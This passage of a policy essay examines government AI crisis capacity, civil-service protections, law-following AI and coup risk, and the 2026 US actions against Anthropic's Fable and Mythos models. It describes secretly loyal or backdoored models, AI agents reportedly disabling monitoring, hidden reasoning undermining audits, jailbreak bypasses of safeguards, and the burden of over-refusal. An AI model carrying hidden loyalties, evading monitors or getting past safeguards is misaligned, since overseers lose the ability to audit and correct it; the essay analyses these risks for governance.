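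They leave open where the corps should be based. Some researchers at frontier developers told them they would be less willing to work for the Department of Homeland Security, partly because of its reputation for bureaucracy. The White House would attract good people, but its programmes can lose support when a president's priorities change. The White House also looks like the worst choice for authoritarian risk, because the president's own staff would pick the experts, call them up and hear their findings first. The Energy Department has far more scientists and a better claim to being neutral.

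### What governments have tried

Britain built a permanent team. When it set up the taskforce that became UK AISI in 2023, the responsible ministry had one full-time researcher in frontier AI. UK AISI has since advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, well above ordinary civil service pay. Frontier developers still pay far more, so many of the people it recruits from them presumably come for the work itself. But the team took about three years to reach its present size, which is too slow for a government that starts hiring only once a crisis has begun.

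In December 2025, the United States launched Tech Force to recruit technologists in bulk. It places them in agencies for up to two years and aimed to hire 1,000 in its first cohort. ClearanceJobs' *200k salaries and national impact* (2026) lists 29 initial partner companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia. By May 2026, Tech Force had hired about 200 people but only 10 had started work, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*. About 60 had started by June and about 500 by November.

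That is half the target, but it is a lot by federal standards. The Biden administration's AI hiring drive brought in around 250 people in a year, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*. Scott Kupor heads the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal personnel agency that runs the programme. In Nextgov's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026), he blamed a "heavyweight process" of rules for the shortfall. Those rules slow down good hiring, but it would be a mistake to scrap them all, because some exist to stop politicians from giving jobs to their friends.

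The Tech Force doesn't provide surge capacity, though, because it mostly recruits people early in their careers to improve agencies' everyday technology. Few of them will know how to find a backdoor in a frontier model, and they leave just as they have learned how the government works. *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026) describes a House bill that would make it easier for them to stay.

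In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, including the chief technology officers of Meta and Palantir and a senior executive from OpenAI. They were to advise the Army for about 120 hours a year. This shows that a government can skip most of its usual steps when it wants to, but a response team would need more people working many more hours. Military rank also has a drawback, because reserve officers on duty are subject to military law and can't simply quit if they dislike an order, as civilian experts can.

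### When experts own shares in the companies they judge

Hiring an expert gives officials no new legal power, so Winter and Bullock's staffing proposals look safe. But hiring can still change who influences how a government uses the powers it already has.

Suppose a company's model has harmed people, and officials ask an engineer on loan from a rival whether to have it withdrawn. She holds $3 million in her employer's shares, which might rise if she says yes. An engineer from the company that made the model would have the opposite incentive. Both engineers may understand the model better than anyone else available, but their conflicts of interest would make them bad judges of whether to withdraw it.

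Government should separate examining the model from advising on what to do with it. Both engineers could help with the technical work, and the developer's staff could answer questions as witnesses. The assessment that goes to officials should come from people with no stake in either company, such as permanent staff or academics. Reservists should declare their holdings when they join, so that nobody has to sort this out on the first day. O'Brien and colleagues suggest "ethical walls" that keep experts away from information and decisions that could enrich them, which would help with less direct conflicts.

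An agency in a hurry could hire an engineer with a conflict of interest through a contractor, because the financial rules for federal employees generally don't apply to contractors' staff. Crisis contracts should therefore require the same declarations from those staff.

### When companies lend their staff

A company that lends the government an engineer learns how officials think and whom to call, even if the engineer behaves perfectly, and may be better placed to win contracts. If its own model caused the crisis, helping with the response can also repair its reputation. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge these motives but think the danger is limited, because the work is technical and brief.

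That is convincing for someone who serves once for two weeks, but less so for a reservist who trains with the same officials for ten years, or for the Tech Force, whose partner companies can also supply some of their own workers to government temporarily. According to Wikipedia's *United States Tech Force*, recruits may take leave from their companies and keep their shares.

A few rules would limit this influence. The government could cap the share of reservists from any one employer and publish how many each employer has lent. It could also bar reservists from work on contracts or regulation. O'Brien and colleagues suggest imposing a similar ban on staff on loan from companies and telling Congress whenever an agency uses the power to borrow them. They also give good reasons not to restrict such loans to declared emergencies. Agencies tend to stretch the meaning of "emergency", and the restriction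 would prevent anyone from recruiting or training the experts beforehand.

Service in the corps should also stay voluntary. A president who could compel people to serve could punish a company for its criticism by taking its best engineers, while leaving a friendly company alone.

### When experts can be dismissed for unwelcome findings

Studies of democratic breakdown suggest that impartial officials protect democracy, and officials find it easier to be impartial if nobody can sack them for it. The United States has been moving the other way. In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management issued a rule creating a job category called Schedule Policy/Career, which covers career posts of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026). People in these posts lose the right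 to appeal against dismissal, though Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule* notes that agencies must still hire them on merit.

The think tank EPI estimates that the rule could cover about 50,000 employees. On 3 June President Trump moved nearly 8,000 posts into the category (Bogardus, 2026, *Trump strips civil service protections from thousands of workers*). That is fewer than one in 200 federal workers.

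The administration defends this on democratic grounds. OPM's *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2025) contends that many career officials pursue their own political preferences instead of the elected president's agenda, and that voters can't hold them accountable. That complaint is reasonable when an official quietly blocks a lawful policy, but it has little force against a scientist who reports that a model helped a beginner make a virus, because who won the election doesn't affect whether the report is true.

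But "policy-advocating" could be read to cover scientists, since a finding that a model is dangerous is practically a recommendation to act on it. *Trump Administration Issues Final Rule on “Schedule Policy/Career” Positions in Federal Government* (2026), from AERA, an association of education researchers, warns that the category could extend to staff at federal research and statistical agencies.

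Employees in the new category also have weaker whistleblower protection. OPM (2026) says that their own agencies will enforce the ban on retaliation, instead of the Office of Special Counsel, a separate watchdog. An expert whose boss wanted to suppress a finding would have to complain to the agency that the boss helps run.

Officials can punish employees without reclassifying them. In August 2026 Pete Waterman, who runs the federal programme for approving cloud services, wrote on LinkedIn that the preference for military veterans had made Tech Force hiring difficult. FedScoop reports that he was temporarily put on leave because of the post. His complaint was about recruitment, which is much less sensitive than a report that a friendly company's model is unsafe. The testing centre also lost a director within days of his appointment in April.

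Political screening can start before someone is hired. The administration asked applicants for nonpartisan jobs to write an essay on how they would advance Trump's policies. According to Anews' *US judge blocks Trump administrations loyalty question for job applicants* (2026), lawyers for the unions said more than 70,000 job postings had included the question. OPM defended it as optional. In September a federal judge blocked the question, finding that it probably violated applicants' right to free speech.

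Congress could protect AI experts without protecting every official who resists a president. A law could classify jobs testing models and investigating incidents as non-policy positions, and let the people who hold them challenge a dismissal before a body outside their agency. Presidents could still decide how to respond to the experts' findings. The Office of Special Counsel wouldn't be enough by itself, because Trump dismissed its head in 2025, so experts should also be able to go to court.

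Reservists have another job to return to, so the threat of dismissal is weaker for them, though a government could still put pressure on a university that depends on its grants. O'Brien and colleagues want the new hiring law to exempt crisis experts from the usual rules on termination, so that agencies can quickly remove anyone who performs badly. That is sensible in an emergency, but an official could also use the exemption to immediately dismiss an expert who says something inconvenient. The law could allow immediate removal but require the agency to give a written reason and send it to Congress with the expert's unfinished findings.

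## Should government use advanced AI itself in order to keep up?

A government that can't hire enough experts could give some of their work to AI systems. For example, an AI model monitoring the inbox at Services Australia could have read OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach within a minute and alerted whoever was on duty. But a government could also have AI systems read citizens' messages or direct the police, and those systems might carry out orders that a person would refuse.

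### The case for starting early

Vaintrob (2025) argues in *The AI Adoption Gap* that the US government was falling behind companies in its use of AI and that the gap would probably widen. Private employers' job adverts were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI, and public-sector professionals reported in surveys that they used AI less than most Americans did. These figures are nearly two years old, and job adverts are a poor measure of whether an agency could cope with a crisis. Vaintrob attributes the gap to scarce technical staff, slow purchasing, old computer systems, and little reward for officials who try something new. These causes are more persuasive than the figures because they change slowly.

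A government without good AI tools may be unable to follow what AI companies and their systems are doing, and may lose influence to groups with better tools, including its own suppliers. Vaintrob's best argument is that an agency that puts off using AI may have to adopt it during an emergency, when there is no time to test it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) adds that people may soon be unable to check advanced systems unaided, so regulators might need trusted AI to monitor untrusted systems.

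Vaintrob recommends "win-win" measures that make AI adoption faster and safer. Agencies could hire more engineers, who would choose better products and notice when one misbehaved. Once one agency had vetted a product, others could use it without repeating the work. Better data systems would make AI more useful and let agencies control what it can read. Vaintrob also wants backup systems, and staff who can take over if an automated system fails.

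However, some parts of the government have been slower than others. By Vaintrob's figures, the Defense Department accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026) notes reports that the US military had used Anthropic's model Claude in its raid on Venezuela and for targeting in Iran. Forethought, a research organisation, published both this paper and Vaintrob's. A general push for faster adoption could therefore mostly help the military, which has the weapons and needs the least encouragement to adopt AI.

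### The officers who refused

Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that a leader could replace these people with AI systems loyal to one person and seize power without persuading anyone.

South Korea came close to losing its democracy in December 2024, and people who refused or delayed orders helped to save it. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at 22:27 on 3 December and sent troops to the National Assembly, where lawmakers were gathering to overturn it. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) recounts that the troops' helicopters needed permission from Colonel Kim Moon-sang to cross Seoul's airspace. He refused three times because they wouldn't clearly explain their purpose. The troops arrived at 23:40, about 40 minutes late, and at 01:02 the Assembly voted to end martial law. Without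 the delay, the troops would have had about two hours to stop the vote instead of 82 minutes.

Others resisted too. Seven military lawyers objected to an order to seize the election commission's servers. A lawmaker told The Korea Times (2024) that the troops sent there removed nothing because they were passively resisting. The police chief sent officers to the Assembly but didn't carry out an order to arrest lawmakers. One army corps stayed put after its legal director advised that the declaration was unconstitutional.

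These refusals weren't the only reason the plan failed. Amnesty International's *A 6-hour lesson from Korea* (2025) describes thousands of civilians blocking military vehicles and helping lawmakers climb over walls, while parts of the military obeyed. But an air traffic system that approved every flight the president wanted would have let the helicopters through at once.

Officials also have reasons to refuse that an AI system lacks. In September 2026 a Seoul court sentenced five former commanders to between 9 and 18 years in prison for their part in the plot, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). O'Keefe and colleagues point out that an AI system wouldn't fear prison, and that its victims might have nobody to sue. In their example, a prisoner whose warden denies them medicine out of spite can usually seek damages from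 the warden under US law. If an AI system ran the prison and tricked the medical staff into withholding the medicine, the prisoner might have no legal remedy.

### Advantages that don't require replacing anyone

A small group could gain a large advantage if it alone could use the best models for hacking, political strategy or weapons design. AI companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. Forethought notes that a recent executive order gives parts of the US government access up to 30 days before other trusted partners. There are good defensive reasons for this, but opposition parties and courts don't get the same early access.

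A model might also have a secret loyalty. In Forethought's scenario, the head of an AI company tells its AI researchers to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model passes the loyalty on to its successors, and one of them eventually runs military equipment. Researchers have built models that hide their goals until a trigger appears, but Forethought judged in 2025 that secretly changing a prominent model would still be very hard.

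*AI-Enabled Coups* relies mostly on scenarios. A coup by robots would require an army that had already replaced many of its soldiers, though not necessarily most, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions. Other parts of the danger are closer. British testers have seen commercial models take over a defended network, and a president could use obedient AI clerks to pick out opponents for tax audits.

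### AI that refuses illegal orders

The law-following AI that Winter and Bullock suggest would refuse illegal orders and would also refuse to use illegal methods to carry out lawful ones. O'Keefe and colleagues think current models can read statutes and court rulings directly, so programmers no longer need to translate each law into code, which lawyers used to assume would be necessary.

Congress would first decide which laws the systems must follow, starting with the Constitution and serious crimes. Developers would train models to follow these laws, and a model would need a minimum score on a compliance test before an agency could use it in a sensitive job. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest that courts could cancel official orders that came from AI systems not designed to follow the law, and that Congress could let people harmed by such systems sue the government.

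Testers might give a model thousands of simulated orders, some illegal but disguised as routine, and count how often it wrongly obeys or wrongly refuses. According to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, a good test has to resemble real cases and stay out of the models' training data. The answers are also hard to mark, since lawyers disagree and judges often leave part of their reasoning out of their opinions. Models know a lot of law (OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades on law school exams in 2025), but a model that can recognise an illegal order might still carry it out.

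Even a very accurate AI system could frustrate officials by refusing many lawful orders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency gives its system a million orders a year and 100 of them are illegal. If the system refuses 99% of the illegal orders and only 0.1% of the lawful ones, it will correctly refuse 99 orders and wrongly refuse about 1,000. More than nine out of ten refusals would be mistakes, and officials would soon demand a way to override them, which a president planning a coup could then use.

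A careful plotter could also split an illegal plan into steps that look lawful. One official might ask for lawmakers' home addresses to improve their security, and another for a plan to close the roads around parliament. Forethought therefore wants reviewers to look for patterns across many sessions, as well as having the model judge each request. It also recommends that independent auditors examine a model's training data and code for secret loyalties, because a model with such loyalties could pass every test.

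### Who decides what is lawful at midnight?

People can struggle to tell whether an order is legal, and they may still disagree about it afterwards. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun received a medal for telling troops not to cross Seogang Bridge on their way to South Korea's National Assembly. In August 2026 special prosecutors charged him with taking part in the insurrection, as reported in The Asia Business Daily's *"Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge": Colonel Cho Seonghyun Referred to Trial*. An earlier special prosecutor had not charged him, finding that he had responded passively to his orders or refused them.

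According to Segye Ilbo's *서강대교 넘지마라” 조성현 대령 결국 재판행…내란 혐의*, prosecutors say Cho told units at 23:17 to take batons to the Assembly. They also say he didn't withdraw his troops after his commander told him at 00:43 to drag lawmakers out, and they suspect he changed sides only after the vote. Cho's side says he thought it was a surprise counter-terrorism drill. According to OhmyNews' *'내란 가담 안했다'는 조성현에게 재판장이 건넨 질문*, his lawyer argued at his first hearing in November that it was hard to judge at the time which parts of his orders were unlawful. Two teams of prosecutors had months to study the evidence and reached different conclusions about that night. An AI system in Cho's position would have had minutes to decide, and perhaps only its commander's account of what was happening.

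O'Keefe and colleagues consider several ways for an AI system to decide what the law requires. It could rely on its own reading of the law, but it might reach a strange conclusion and apply it across a whole agency. It could instead predict how a court would rule, which keeps human judges as the authority. But many legal limits on a president never reach a court, and the system's prediction would have to ignore the possibility of a bribed judge or a pardon.

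A government AI system could also defer to the government's own legal advice. In the United States, the Justice Department can issue legal opinions that bind the executive branch. A system that deferred to these opinions would offer little protection against a president with compliant lawyers. But a law requiring it to ignore them might conflict with the president's constitutional powers. Judges could also have too much influence if one ruling immediately changed how every government system behaved. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that panels of randomly chosen judges should hear such disputes.

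Nobody has solved this problem, but some narrow rules would avoid much of it. Forethought tentatively suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could deal with a domestic uprising. That rule requires far less legal judgement than "follow the law". For other actions against people inside the country, a system could stop when uncertain and refer the decision to a named official, who would be legally responsible for it. Colonel Kim did something similar when he held up the helicopters until someone explained why they were coming. The same caution could be disastrous in a foreign war, where a weapon that failed to fire when it should might leave allied soldiers undefended.

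### Suppliers, rival institutions and logs

Buying from several suppliers reduces the damage that a secretly loyal model could do, since other companies' systems could monitor or resist it. But Forethought warns that this fails if every supplier used the same AI developer's model to design its products. Having several suppliers also does little to stop a president who demands obedience from all of them. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses shows that suppliers can face heavy political pressure over the restrictions they set.

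Forethought also wants to divide command of military systems. Each officer could control only a small group of autonomous weapons, or large operations could require several people's approval, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful orders. The limit per person would have to be low if a few battalions are enough for a coup.

Legislatures and courts need good AI too. Without it, Congress would take weeks to read the thousands of pages of legal argument that a president's staff could produce overnight with AI. Forethought recommends training and custom tools for legislators and judges. It also recommends giving the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, more capacity to inspect national security uses of AI. Congress will also have a political reason to examine those uses closely from January 2027, when the president's opponents will control both houses.

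Inspectors can't check much without records. Government contracts often forbid AI companies to keep any data about how officials use their models, so the companies can't detect abuse themselves. Forethought wants agencies to log their AI use comprehensively and the law to treat the logs as federal records. Software would flag suspicious activity to an outside body, such as a congressional committee or the court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance.

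In December 2026, UK AISI reported that frontier models increasingly solved hard problems without visible reasoning. This weakens Forethought's argument that AI is easier to audit than people because it "thinks out loud". Logs should therefore record what a system was told to do, what data it opened and what it did, as well as any explanation it gave. Someone outside the agency should keep a copy, since OpenAI has already found its own agents disabling monitoring. Access to the logs should also be limited, or a president could search them for officials who had asked an AI system whether an order was legal.

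### Which uses carry little risk?

The five questions for telling a capacity to protect from a power to coerce give very different answers for different uses of AI:

| Question | Sorting incident reports | Finding flaws in the government's own software | Directing police or soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Nobody | Nobody outside government | Anyone they can arrest or shoot |
| Whose data does it use? | Mostly companies' | The government's own | Potentially everyone's |
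| Who else sees the result? | The company knows what it sent | The staff who fix the flaws | Often nobody, because of secrecy |
| How many people must cooperate to misuse it? | A few, to hide a report | A few, if they turn it on outsiders | Perhaps one |
| How easily can someone reverse it? | Staff can read the originals | Staff can undo a bad repair | Deaths are permanent, and retraining human replacements takes years |

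Sorting reports is a good first use of AI for government. A dishonest official could set the system to ignore warnings about a company they favor, but inspectors could catch this by reading a sample of the original reports. Finding software flaws is another good use, particularly now that attackers use AI to find them. As with models borrowed for testing, someone could turn the tool on an opponent's computers, so agencies should be able to use it only on systems they own or have the owner's permission to test.

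Surveillance belongs in the same category as policing and military command, even if the AI system only reads information and never gives an order. AI labour would make it cheap to watch everyone and would let a government enforce every minor law against its opponents. Requiring a person to approve each arrest is a weak safeguard if AI has chosen the suspects and the officer has ten seconds to look at each name.

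Most measures that prepare a government for AI catastrophes leave in place the people who might refuse an abusive order. Using AI in policing or the army can remove those people, and I would accept a slower government to keep them in those jobs. O'Keefe and colleagues are reluctant to ban AI from such work, partly because foreign rivals may not show the same restraint. Foreign competition is a serious reason to use AI against foreign attacks, but a much weaker reason to let AI choose which citizens to arrest.

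According to Forethought, the only specific US rules on autonomous weapons are in a Defense Department directive, which the department could withdraw at any time. Congress could use its annual defence bill to write the most important limits into law, including a requirement for human soldiers in any domestic operation.

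## What happened when the US government used coercive powers it already had?

Few laws govern military AI, so a supplier's contract can be the main limit on what the armed forces do with a model. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two such limits, and the Pentagon blacklisted it under procurement law. In June the Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic, which then cut off access to its two newest models for everyone. Congress wrote these laws years before Anthropic's models existed, and officials used them without publishing much evidence that the company's products were dangerous.

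### The Pentagon blacklists Anthropic

The military began using Claude in March 2025 under a government-specific usage policy, and in September it demanded access for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to remove every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. This account comes from the company's own court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

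The Pentagon threatened either to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would keep Claude out of defence work, or to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to change the model. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too risky to use and the second that the country can't do without it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline of 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February, according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026).

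Anthropic didn't give way. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, Hegseth's announcement would have stopped military contractors from selling Anthropic the computing power it runs on. *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026) pointed out three days later that neither man had cited a law.

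Formal notices followed on 4 March under two procurement statutes. In its court brief, Anthropic (2026) states that it received one written determination, dated 3 March, only on 19 March. Challenges to the two designations went to different courts, so the company had to fight two cases:

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC |
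| First ruling | 26 March: blocks the designation for the time being | 8 April: refuses to pause the designation |
| Main ruling | August: finds unlawful retaliation and blocks it permanently | 25 September: upholds it by two votes to one |
| Effect in late November | The Pentagon can't enforce it | The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found in March that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in the press, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. In her August ruling, she added that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

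The Washington court was more willing to trust the Pentagon. In April it left the designation in place even though it thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing authorised work. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the statute applies to what a supplier does, whatever its motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that a contractor that is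 honest about its restrictions isn't the kind of risk the statute covers.

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the majority's reading may turn a tool for dealing with hostile suppliers into one the government can use against any American company whose restrictions conflict with what it wants to do. This complicates the idea of law-following AI. If a company trained its model to refuse illegal orders, and the model refused an order the Pentagon considered legal, the company might also count as a supply chain risk.

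The ruling may not last. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

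The Pentagon's stated fear was partly technical. Engineers could have checked whether Anthropic could change a model the military was already running, and whether anyone would notice. Lin found no articulable basis for believing the company would sabotage Claude. The appeals court thought the known restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute were enough.

### The order of 12 June

The Trump administration had opposed AI regulation, but it began to change course after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model was very good at hacking. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on frontier models. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that the order told national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and then a framework for developers to volunteer unreleased models for review. The government would have up to 30 days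 with each model, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*. The order explicitly stated that it created no licensing requirement.

On 9 June, before the framework existed, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners to use in defending computer systems.

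Two days later Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, told the White House that Fable's safeguards might not hold. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to invent a problem. At least five other companies contacted officials, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*. Officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. The treasury secretary, the commerce secretary, the national cyber director and several White House aides were among those who took part, according to Politico reporting relayed in NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*.

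The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June and reportedly gave it 90 minutes to comply. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone. Users had lost Fable by about 10 p.m., according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to verify the nationality of hundreds of millions of users. The order could therefore have left the company with an identity register that a government might later want to see.

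The Commerce Department didn't publish the order, so lawyers had to guess its legal basis. The most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the department can send a company a private letter saying that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that officials have used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chip technology to particular Chinese buyers. They had never used one to bar all foreigners from using a product that had no export restrictions the day before.

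*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this legal basis as at least plausible, unlike the Pentagon's designation. Under the export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California counts as exporting it to that person's country. But people who use Fable never receive its weights, which stay on the company's servers. Export law hasn't traditionally covered foreigners' use of software that runs on American machines. In January the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

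### What did officials know?

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers got around Fable's safeguards and had it identify a number of software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. The dispute is about how much that mattered.

David Sacks, who had been the White House's AI adviser, said the bypass could help make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. A senior official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". Another blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Officials also complained that Anthropic hadn't waited for the government to set up the clearing house mentioned in the June order (The Decoder, *The US government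 may be asking Anthropic the impossible*). That complaint is weak, because the review was supposed to be voluntary and the framework wasn't due until August.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the directive gave no details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic later repeated the work in Amazon's report with other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code, including Anthropic's older Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

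Most outside experts who spoke up agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's report at the company's request, thought it described ordinary defensive work and called the government's response wildly disproportionate. More than 100 security experts and executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that other models could do the same things, and that the order took good tools from defenders while Chinese models with public weights were only months behind.

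Anthropic ran those tests itself, however, and stood to gain a great deal from the result. Officials also had some reason to doubt the safeguards. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) notes that UK AISI took only hours to find a bypass of Fable's safeguards for single exchanges, and days to extend it to longer tasks. But Anthropic had disclosed this when it released the model, and in April UK AISI had also bypassed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. If a bypass alone justified withdrawal, few frontier models could have stayed on the market.

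There is no public evidence that a technical body assessed Amazon's report before the order went out. The obvious candidate was the Commerce Department's own testing centre, then called CAISI, which already had an agreement to test Anthropic's models. Its researchers examined Fable's old and new safeguards afterwards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department cut off the models before its own experts told it that the original safeguards were strong.

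The evidence is mixed on whether the order continued the Pentagon's feud with Anthropic. Suspicion is understandable, because Hegseth celebrated the order and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* described it as one more attempt to use the law against a company the administration disliked. But several departments had worked closely with Anthropic that spring, and officials tried persuasion first. OpenAI, which had no such feud, soon came under similar pressure.

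### How access returned

The Commerce Department began to loosen the order on 26 June. In a letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", according to Fortune (2026). Listed organisations and their foreign employees could use Mythos again, as could Anthropic's foreign employees. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that the letter didn't settle when using a model over the internet counts as an export.

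The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day after being unavailable for 19 days. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more of programmers' harmless requests. The company promised to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos stayed limited to approved American organisations. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that the two sides negotiated these terms in private, so the next company has no guidance on what would get its model switched off or restored.

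America's allies also lost access, including some that had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. On 5 June Trump had told national security agencies to make sure that no company could disable AI that American forces rely on. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* observes that a week later his government made a company cut off friendly countries in much the same way.

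Anthropic obeyed and negotiated, so no court decided whether the order was lawful. A judge would have struggled to rule in time, since the San Francisco case took almost six months to reach a final ruling and the models were back in under three weeks. A president could therefore use the same kind of letter again without having had to defend it in court.

### From one order to a system of permission

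On the day the Mythos restrictions eased, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models and released them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned a general release, but the administration asked it to wait. OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Officials approved a broad release on 8 July, 12 days after the announcement.

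The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a government request is hardly voluntary when another company has just lost its best products for refusing one. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion within weeks of the executive order. Its author had predicted that the "voluntary" testing programme would really be a compulsory approval system.

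"Licensing" is a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6. OpenAI had a finished product, officials decided who could have it, and the public got it when officials agreed. It is less clear how well the description fits later models, because the government reportedly finished its framework in early August but didn't release it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) found in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still secret and that outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered, who had access to them, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments. The question about sharing mattered in practice because the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to keep their newest models from British testers.

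In an earlier essay for the Center for American Progress, Conner describes how a president could abuse such a system. Officials might name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. They might hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. Neither is known to have happened, but a secret framework would make either hard to discover.

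Delaying a model is also much easier to hide than withdrawing one. When Fable disappeared, its users noticed within hours and security experts soon organised a protest. An unreleased model has no users to notice a delay, and a company hoping for quick approval has good reason not to complain. OpenAI did announce the government's request in June, but nothing seems to require the next developer to do the same.

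Officials could keep the hacking test secret and still publish the level of ability that triggers a review. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export rules have worked this way for decades. The encryption key lengths and processor speeds at which controls apply are public, while the government's assessment methods stay classified.

### Would better testing have led to a milder order?

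CNAS thinks the Fable episode shows the cost of having no standing process for judging such reports. It proposes one in which CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce a reported bypass, try it on other companies' models and rate it on four points:

- how many kinds of request it works for
- whether it works in long autonomous tasks as well as single answers
- how dangerous the released abilities are
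- how many people could repeat it

The response would then grow with the danger, from repairing the safeguards to checking users' identities or, at the top, cutting off public access.

If officials had done this on the night of 11 June, they would probably have acted more mildly. The comparison models were already available, so a few testers might have learned within a day or so that weaker models could do the same work. According to Anthropic's evidence, the bypass was narrow and gave access to no new capabilities, which would have been a reason to choose a repair. Something close to a repair eventually ended the dispute, after defenders had gone 19 days without the model.

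The government eased the order after the testing, but that doesn't prove the testing changed officials' minds. Anthropic had also made several promises by then, and Rozenshtein thought the government had its own reason to settle, because a long ban might shake confidence in the American AI industry. Testing could also have justified a wider order. If officials thought that what Fable did was too dangerous for the public, they should have acted against every model that could do it. Instead they acted against Anthropic alone, the one response that good testing would have made very hard to defend.

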